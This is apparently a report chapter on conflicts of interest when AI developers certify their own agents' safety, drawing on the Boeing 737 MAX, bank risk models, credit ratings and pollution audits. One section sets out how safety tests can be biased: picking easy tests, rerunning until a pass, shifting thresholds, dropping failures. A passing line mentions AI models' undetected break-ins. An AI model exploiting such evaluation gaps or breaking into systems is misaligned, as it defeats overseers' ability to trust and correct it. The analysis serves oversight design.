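Disclosure can backfire when a developer states its interest so that readers can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people earned money for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins, with the help of an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. People discounted the advice too little even when they knew about the adviser's interest, and advisers exaggerated more after disclosing it. The advisers felt that they had given fair warning, and they also expected the listener to discount what they said.

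*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined these two motives in further experiments. FORRT's online register of replications lists one direct replication of the paper, by Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. But Sah, like the original researchers, found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate. The evidence that disclosure tempts advisers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves their listeners worse off.

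In everyday life, advisers also have a reputation to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied a market for advice on coin jars where advisers' reputations mattered. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that experiments have given mixed results on whether disclosure works, and argue that it works best in those that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

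AI developers could disclose much more than their interest, though. In the coin-jar experiment, people learned about the adviser from the disclosure but learned nothing about the jar. If a developer publishes its full test results, outsiders can check them. If it discloses only that it earns more from autonomous agents, readers have nothing to check and may not know how much to discount its claims.

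### Where a safety test leaves room for judgement

This kind of bias can affect a result only where someone has a choice to make, and safety tests for AI agents involve many choices. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let its agent delete files without asking, and wants to know how often the agent would delete something the user needs.

Someone first has to choose the test, and the choice can affect the result. An agent that does well on a tidy practice folder may do badly on ten years of confusingly named files. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. The paper bases this claim on incentives and has no data on how often it happens.

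The staff must then decide how hard to try to make the agent fail. They could give it one plainly worded instruction, or spend three weeks on misleading ones. They face the same choice when testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. A model that fails with a single prompt may succeed with better tools and more time, so a developer that stops early may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

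Seeing a test result can also influence the choice of threshold. One lost file in 1,000 deletions may sound acceptable to someone who has just seen a result of one in 1,200. If the result had been one in 800, the same person might have found good reasons for a limit of one in 500. Fixing the threshold before the test prevents this, provided nobody can change it afterwards.

Rerunning a test after each failure makes an unsafe agent more likely to be approved. If an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing each independent attempt, the chance that it fails five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A developer that allows up to five attempts and stops at the first pass will therefore approve about two-thirds of such agents.

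Repeating a test is not wrong in itself. For the table, we assume that half of all agents are safe, as in the earlier example of approvals, and that a safe agent passes a single run 95% of the time.

| Rule for passing | Unsafe agents that pass | Safe agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 95% | 83% |
| At least one pass in five runs | 67% | Almost 100% | 60% |
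| At least three passes in five runs | 6% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Five runs can therefore give a much better or much worse verdict than a single run, depending on the rule for counting them. An outsider who learns only that the agent passed can't tell which rule the developer used. The calculation assumes that the runs differ only by luck. If the developer fixes a real fault after a failure, a new test is proper, although the agent may by then have learned to handle little beyond that particular test.

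Finally, the staff have to interpret the results. Say the agent deleted a file it should have kept, but its instructions were contradictory. The staff could count this as a failure, or decide the test was faulty and exclude the result. If the system can pass with two failures and they have seen four, they need to exclude only two for it to pass.

Small biases add up. Suppose a careful test would pass 5% of unsafe agents, and bias in each of these five choices multiplies that figure by 1.3. The test will then pass nearly 19% of them, though a reviewer might well find any one of the choices reasonable.

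### Whether integrity solves the problem

The money a company stands to earn from certifying its own AI system can bias the judgement of its safety staff, even though many people who work on AI safety took the job because they worry about what AI could do, and some would probably resign before they signed a false statement.

Doctors often raise a similar objection, saying that they would never let money influence them. The National Academies reply that the conflict lies in the situation, so pointing it out accuses nobody of bad motives. Outsiders also can't check those motives, because a professional's work consists of many small decisions, many of them close calls. In the experiments, people who sincerely try to be neutral still favour their own side. Even professionals who assess danger seem to do so. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, cites a finding that psychological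 experts who think they are working for the prosecution give criminal defendants higher risk scores, on the same facts, than experts who think they are working for the defence.

Integrity still matters a lot because it rules out lying. None of these experiments included AI safety staff, so they don't show how large the bias is at an AI developer.

Safety staff may also be biased the other way, towards finding faults. A researcher who discovers alarming behaviour in a model can become well known for it, and recognition is a secondary interest, as money is. If people favour whichever side they are on, a team whose job is to find faults should be inclined to find them. A developer could use this inclination by letting such a team choose the test, the threshold and the number of runs before anyone has seen a result.

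However, the team's colleagues have deadlines, and Brundage et al. describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Whether fault-finding or deadlines have more influence on the verdict depends largely on who can overrule whom. At Anthropic, executives make the final decision on a risk assessment, so a fault-finding team affects the verdict only if it can persuade them.

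## Aviation: delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers faced this conflict of interest long before AI developers did. In the United States, a manufacturer's own engineers make many of the official findings that its aircraft are safe. They act for the regulator, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them. Flying became very safe under this arrangement. But the regulator also approved the Boeing 737 MAX under it, and two of those planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

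### How the regulator delegates its work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a US-made aircraft before anyone can sell or fly it in the country. The manufacturer shows that the design meets the regulations, and the FAA decides whether it does, but the agency delegates some of these decisions to the manufacturer's own staff. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

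The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, because it has limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Regulators in other countries also delegate. As aircraft became more complex, the FAA delegated more. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A 2005 rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company. An experienced company such as Boeing then appoints and manages the engineers itself, with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, then called authorised representatives.

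The new system also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would get fewer questions. Previously, a representative who thought a cockpit warning was inadequate could raise it with the FAA contact who oversaw their work. Under the new system, the concern would normally go to a Boeing manager whose programme would have to pay for a better warning.

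A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed. The old check may have been weaker than the engineer remembered. The FAA rarely removed designees, and in one case it refused to renew a designee more than three years after its first concerns.

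The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. The FAA meant to delegate the low-risk, well-understood parts of a design and keep the new or safety-critical ones for itself. This can work only if somebody recognises which parts are safety-critical, and the manufacturer is usually the first to know.

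### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. Boeing developed the MAX, the fourth generation, under strong pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Many airlines already had pilots who flew the previous generation. If those pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course, airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The chief project engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

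Boeing also had a financial stake in the FAA's decision on pilot training. In December 2011, it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

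Under its contract with Southwest, Boeing stood to earn more if the regulator required less simulator training, which prepares pilots to step in when an aircraft's automatic systems go wrong. This closely parallels an AI developer's interest in less human oversight.

In July 2014, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the previous generation of the 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. The FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016, when it estimated that the computer course they would take instead would last about two hours. The next month, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to bring this about. In March 2017, its chief technical pilot wrote to colleagues that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator.

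### MCAS and the four-second assumption

The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too high in those conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose back down. It did this without any action from the pilots, most of whom did not know that MCAS existed.

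MCAS estimated how high the nose was using a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down needlessly, and could do so repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots would take the movement for a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and respond to stop it within the four seconds that FAA guidance allowed. But a runaway stabiliser does not set off the many other warnings that come with a failed angle sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to those warnings together. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

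Boeing had some evidence of its own from simulator sessions that an engineer reported in November 2012. One test pilot recovered in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in certification means a failure likely to kill several people on board. The slow pilot should have worried Boeing even though two pilots are a tiny sample, because if only one pilot in 20 were that slow, a test of two would include a slow one less than 10% of the time.

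The engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not react in time and therefore rate the failure as catastrophic. Boeing never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

### What Boeing knew and what the FAA heard

Between 2012 and 2017, people at Boeing came across most of the facts that later mattered, but few of those facts reached the FAA. The table draws on records the committee obtained.

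| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | An engineer reports that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | No record that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agrees | No evidence that the representative passed on the reason |
| December 2015 | A representative asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | The concern does not reach the FAA |
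| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS that also works at low speed | Flight-test staff know, but the office overseeing Boeing and the pilot-training staff do not |
| June 2016 | The same representative questions repeated activation after a test flight | The concern does not reach the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing complains to a supplier that a sensor warning does not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA learns of it after the first crash |

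According to Boeing's notes on the June 2013 plan, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee in 2020 that participants at the meeting had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the same notes limit the name to internal use.

The March 2016 redesign gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. Within hours of its approval, Boeing asked the FAA's pilot-training staff to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and they agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later said he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more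 than ten seconds to respond.

In June 2016, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting then concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and no need for a redesign. Boeing has since said its experts judged that crews could handle the problem with well-understood techniques. They may well have believed this, but the belief also suited a programme whose aim was to keep training short, and their colleague's simulator result was evidence against it.

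Over the same years, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, about a third, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, or 87%. The FAA initially kept the review of safety documents on MCAS but later delegated that as well.

### Two crashes

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty angle sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what to do, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain did not record how the crew had solved the problem. The next day, the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

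That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Airfreight News' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*.

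The FAA's decision in December suggests that Boeing's commercial interest does not explain the whole disaster. The agency had no aircraft to sell, yet it chose to wait despite its own alarming estimate.

### Pressure on the people who certified

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, which may matter more for safety. Boeing's chief executive instead pointed out that 97% understood how to report it. These figures are compatible, since employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so.

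About two-thirds of Boeing's representatives did not take part in the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The survey covered all of Boeing's programmes, not just the 737 MAX, and included no question about whether the pressure had changed a finding.

The FAA came under pressure too. In a survey of its safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so this figure is also uncertain. But it suggests that a company can still influence a decision after it moves to the regulator.

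### Competing explanations

Most accounts attribute the 737 MAX crashes to some combination of delegation, concealment, a weak regulator and a rushed schedule. These factors overlap, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The case against delegation is that Boeing's representatives were supposed to keep the FAA informed, but at least four of them knew about the ten-second test and didn't report it, though no rule required them to. The reviewing panel thought that FAA engineers who knew the details of MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the pilots' other controls. However, one of Boeing's representatives did notice the two most important weaknesses, the single sensor and the repeated activation, and raised both with colleagues, who saw no need for a redesign. The conflict of interest seems to have caused harm mainly after the representative raised these concerns,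 because everyone who decided what to do about them worked for Boeing.

There is also good evidence of concealment. The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in June 2020. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including a large increase in its power to lower the nose. Courthouse News reported from the same timeline that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification had not. Boeing's failure to submit the documents would have mattered less if the two groups had shared what they knew.

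Concealment is also connected to delegation, because a regulator that does little of the certification work itself depends on what the company tells it. The committee accepts that Boeing had no duty to disclose some of the most important facts, including the ten-second test.

The FAA was short of people, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. More engineers would probably have helped, but an earlier case, in which FAA managers did not use the expertise the agency had, suggests that they would not have been enough. Before the FAA certified Boeing's 787 in 2011, one of the agency's engineers proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in steel, according to a former colleague's testimony. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided that no enclosure was necessary. After two batteries burned or smoked in January 2013, the FAA grounded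 the 787 and then required a container for the batteries.

The MAX programme was also under schedule pressure. Its managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. A manager at the factory warned of exhausted workers and quality problems, although the committee found no evidence that the production problems contributed to either crash. The tight schedule helps to explain why Boeing's engineers were content with quick answers to awkward questions. But every manufacturer has schedules, and certification is meant to stop an unsafe aircraft regardless of them.

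The committee's Republican leaders drew a milder conclusion from the timeline. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they said that the FAA had followed its process and that the fault lay in assumptions that now needed to be re-evaluated. The DOT Office of Inspector General's full 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, partly supports them. It confirms that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

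Even if everyone followed the certification process, it was flawed because it let the company with the most to gain choose the assumptions and left the regulator unable to tell that they were wrong. The MAX case therefore supports the third premise of the argument about AI developers, that outsiders cannot correct for bias from what a company shows them. It is weaker evidence that money biased any particular engineer, since honest overconfidence would have produced many of the same emails.

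### The safety record under delegation

Delegation also has a strong safety record. US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in an accident in that period. The FAA calculated in August 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% over 20 years. Throughout those years, manufacturers' own staff made findings on the FAA's behalf. The record would be much worse if a conflict of interest made certification worthless.

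The safety record is still weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. Air travel also became safer because of better training, maintenance and air traffic control, and we cannot know how safe it would have been without delegation. Many of the aircraft in service had been certified under the older system, in which the FAA chose the designees. The figures also exclude both MAX crashes, which happened abroad on foreign airlines. Within about six years, the FAA had to ground two Boeing models certified under the newer system, the 787 and the MAX, though the committee does not attribute all of their problems to delegation.

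The record is good evidence that delegation can work, under a regulator's oversight, for designs that engineers understand well. It is weaker evidence for new features such as MCAS, because many safe flights with familiar equipment are little guide to how well people will judge something unfamiliar. The committee thinks the record may even have made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### Reform after the crashes

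The FAA had begun to change its oversight before it grounded the MAX. A 2018 law required it to set up an office to make delegation more consistent, which it did in March 2019. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported on certification in January 2020, after the crashes, and that May the FAA published its plans to address the issues.

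The FAA addressed the gaps between its offices by convening technical advisory boards, one when it recertified the MAX and another for Boeing's 777X. According to a Union College library guide, the boards look for new features that could be catastrophic if they failed, and check whether FAA specialists reviewed every major issue and whether the right offices took part. Such a board might well have caught the redesign of MCAS, which one FAA office knew about but others did not.

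The DOT Office of Inspector General was not convinced that the wider system had improved enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the office's February 2021 audit, but the office still found it unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's representatives. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the office's judgement that "much work remains". A later audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw production of the 737 and 787, according to a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

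During the recertification, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. Boeing had misjudged this reaction time in the original certification. If the staff are right, the company was able to influence a critical test even after two crashes had drawn worldwide attention.

### What carries over to AI

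A person who supervises an AI agent is in some ways in the position of a MAX pilot, because the developer's claim that the agent is safe may depend on someone noticing a bad action and stopping it in time. A developer that drops an approval step on the grounds that users can always interrupt the agent is making an assumption much like Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The developer should be able to show how quickly ordinary users notice a problem when they don't expect one and are busy with other things.

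Boeing redesigned MCAS to be more powerful without repeating its analysis. An AI developer might similarly loosen a safeguard without reassessing its conclusion that the risk is low.

AI developers also work under fewer constraints than Boeing did. The employees who certified the MAX had a formal duty to the regulator, which could in principle remove them. The staff who assess an AI model for its developer generally have no such duty. Self-certification without regulatory oversight is therefore unlikely to be more reliable than delegated certification with it.

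Aviation also differs from AI in its standards. The FAA's rules define a catastrophic failure, and an outsider can check a design against them. For example, the acting head of the FAA could say that the sensor warning had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. AI developers largely set their own thresholds, so a critic may have no firm standard to hold them to. An agreed standard can still contain a bad number, as the guidance on reaction times did.

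The FAA could also ground every MAX in the country by order. The US government came close to this with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it had no agreed threshold of danger to apply. AI developers can restore an approval step for all their customers within hours, whereas the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. A wrong decision to loosen oversight is therefore easier to reverse in AI, provided that somebody finds out. But AI failures can be harder to notice than an airliner crash, and Anthropic took months to discover its models' break-ins.

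Aviation also had a long record of failures to learn from. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing could have used such reports to estimate how often MCAS would receive a false reading. An AI developer has much less data for estimating how often a new agent will do something rare and harmful. Its estimate will be more uncertain even if everyone involved is impartial, which leaves more room for commercial interests to influence the result.

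## Finance: banks' own risk models and ratings paid for by issuers

It is hard to measure how far commercial interest biases judgement from the emails and test reports that the 737 MAX investigators had. Finance has much better data. Banks make thousands of predictions about which borrowers will fail to repay, and a year later anyone with the records can count how many defaulted.

Two arrangements in finance resemble the certification of AI systems. A large bank can use its own model to calculate how risky its loans are, and the result determines how much capital it must hold. This is close to self-certification, although a supervisor has to approve the model before the bank can use it. When a company sells a bond, it pays an outside agency to rate the bond, so the agency works for a party that wants a good rating.

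### How a lower risk estimate saves a bank money

Most of the money a bank lends belongs to depositors and other creditors. The bank's capital is the shareholders' part, which absorbs losses first. Regulators set a minimum level of capital because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, so a bank with too little can pass its losses on to the public.

Under the simpler rules, a bank typically needs €8 of capital for every €100 it lends to a company without collateral, however safe the company is. That encourages banks to lend to risky companies, which pay more interest without increasing the capital the bank needs. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement.

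If a borrower's true chance of default is 0.49%, the formula requires about €5.85 of capital per €100 lent. If the bank estimates the chance at 0.38%, it needs only €5.19. If the loan earns a profit of 60 cents a year either way, the lower estimate raises the shareholders' return on their capital from 10.3% to 11.6%. The borrower is no safer, but the bank has 66 cents less capital to absorb losses.

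### What German banks predicted and what happened

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks' risk estimates fell once those estimates determined capital requirements. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, the 45 that adopted the model-based approach made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others.

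Many companies borrowed from more than one of the 45 banks, so the researchers could compare two banks' same-year estimates of the chance that the same company would default. The estimates were 22–29% lower where they determined the bank's capital requirement.

The actual defaults show which bank was wrong. In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had predicted on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold. On other loans, the predicted default rates were about right or slightly too high.

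The gap was widest for the borrowers that the banks called safest. The researchers sorted the loans under the new approach into four equal groups and calculated how much capital the formula would have required if the banks had predicted defaults correctly:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital required per €100, using the estimate | Capital required per €100, using actual defaults |
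|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the safest group, the banks predicted that about 6 borrowers in 10,000 would default, and 53 did. Under the formula, a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most for these borrowers. Across all the loans, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they had to hold.

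Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. And the banks charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, on average 8.8% compared with 7.9%. The researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. But if the inferred rates are right, the banks' loan pricing reflected the risk better than the estimates they reported to the supervisor.

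This need not have involved fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the banks did not cut their risk estimates for existing borrowers, a change that a supervisor would easily have noticed. Most of the error came from new loans. A loan officer's doubts about a company's management are hard to verify, and the new rules gave banks a reason to leave such doubts out of their estimates.

Selection could also produce this result without any bank deliberately lowering its estimates. If several banks honestly assess a company, the most optimistic one will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the recorded risk estimates will be too low on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they think the interest rates suggest that banks knew about the understatement. An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing ten versions of an agent and releasing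 the one with the fewest failures, because some of that version's good result will be luck.

The supervisors had approved all of these models, but they had hundreds to check, saw them one at a time, and did not see what interest the banks charged. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers were more likely to default, yet they underestimated the overall level of risk, which determines how much protection is enough. This matters for the argument that developers should judge their own systems because they understand them best.

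### Banks that are short of capital

Similarly, regulators use a bank's own estimate of its risk to set capital for its trading. This estimate, called value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the estimate is accurate, losses should exceed it an average of 0.63 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 by large American, European and Canadian banks. Losses exceeded the banks' estimates an average of 0.54 times a quarter, so the estimates look accurate overall.

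When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), its losses exceeded its own risk estimate 1.17 more times in the following quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate estimates.

A crisis can both reduce banks' capital and make their models fail, so Begley and colleagues compared banks in the same quarter. They also studied a rule under which a bank whose losses exceed its own risk estimate five times in a year faces closer scrutiny and, usually, a higher capital requirement. Banks just past this limit had such losses almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just short of it. The researchers attribute this to incentives, since a bank below the limit has a strong reason to stay there, while a bank above it has already incurred much of the penalty.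 If so, the threat of a penalty discourages banks from understating their risk, but only until they incur it.

In the United States, large banks often share a loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default separately. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version, Plosser and Santos (2014), put the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital at up to one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. Undated slides by Plosser and Santos give a maximum of 20%. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found wide disagreement among nine large US banks, but only a few were consistently high or low. Much of the variation may therefore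 be ordinary disagreement, with an added downward bias at the banks that gain most from a low estimate.

These studies are the best evidence so far that a financial interest biases judgements of risk, because they compare how parties with different amounts at stake judged the same thing. They were possible because several banks assess the same borrower and defaults are common enough to count. Usually nobody outside an AI developer has estimated the same agent's failure rate under the same conditions, so a bias of the same size would be much harder to find.

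### A limit on what the model can save

Bank regulators kept the models but limited how much a bank can gain from them. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which drafts the international standards, agreed on an "output floor". A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines its capital requirement, under the standard rules. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard rules require €8 of capital for every €100 a bank has lent, the floor is €5.80. A bank whose model produced €1.90 would have to hold €5.80, which happens to be close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the safest group of German loans.

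The European Union began applying the floor in January 2025, at 50%. The floor is due to rise to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027.

A bank can reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimates only until it reaches the floor. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates in one part of the business can offset optimistic ones elsewhere. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans are very safe and gives it a reason to replace them with riskier ones. Regulators accepted some of the old problem to rely less on banks' own estimates.

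An equivalent for AI agents would be a minimum level of human oversight that the developer's own test results could not reduce. For example, a person might have to approve any payment above a certain size, however well the agent did in testing. Such a rule would sometimes waste people's time, for the same reason that the floor sometimes wastes capital.

### When the issuer pays for the rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA for the safest borrowers down through AA, A and BBB to lower grades. Investors once paid for ratings, but Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

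Moody's had been charging bond issuers for ratings for four years when S&P began doing so in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P made the change, Moody's ratings were higher. Afterwards S&P's rose until there was no difference, while Moody's did not change how it charged. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain why S&P caught up, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

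The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest a year. It occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay a larger fee or had more to gain from a better rating, both of which made the conflict greater.

Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults. It attributes this to issuers telling an agency under contract things they would not tell the public. S&P may have rated some bonds too low before 1974 because it lacked information. Issuer payment could both bias ratings upward and give agencies better information. An AI developer might likewise show more to an evaluator it has hired than to others.

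### Mortgage-linked ratings and the limits of reputation

One would also expect reputation to keep an agency honest when it rates corporate bonds. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* gives the usual argument that ratings are worthless once investors stop trusting them, so no single fee is worth the damage. But it also cites several studies in which the way an agency charges did affect its ratings. The modest change at S&P and the better prediction of defaults are consistent with reputation having some restraining effect, but neither study isolates that effect.

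Reputation was a much weaker check on rating agencies in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank pools loans or mortgage-linked securities and sells claims on the pool in slices. The top slice is paid first, so it is the safest. The deal is more valuable when an agency will rate a larger part of the pool AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often gave a AAA rating to a larger share of the deal than its own main model supported. According to the working paper (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and its adjustments added about 12 percentage points on average. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share. In the lowest fifth of deals by that measure, the model supported 43%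 and the agency allowed 69%, while in the highest fifth the agency made almost no adjustment.

The researchers found that some likely good reasons for an analyst to overrule the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs began making large losses in mid-2007, and the agencies downgraded huge numbers of AAA slices over the next two years. Deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades, so the analysts' judgment did not make the ratings more accurate.

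The agency had little bargaining power. The banks that put CDOs together could use its software for free to work out the likely rating in advance. If they disliked the agency's assumptions, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and use another agency. CDOs were also fairly new, so investors lacked the kind of long default record that helped them judge ratings of corporate bonds. AI agents also lack a long track record, so an evaluator's reputation is probably a weaker safeguard for them than for a mature product.

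*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, puts more of the blame on regulators. If the rules let a bank hold less capital against a AAA security, the buyer wants a generous rating as much as the seller does, and neither is paying for accuracy. Making investors pay for ratings would not fix that. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the result. A business that has built its operations around an AI agent might be as reluctant as the agent's developer to hear bad news about it.

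### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Studies of ratings have to rely on past changes that researchers didn't control, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers were able to change the rules for environmental audits. Factories there with high potential to pollute must submit an audit each year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

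Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. They left about half under the usual system and made four changes for the rest, whom they picked at random:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
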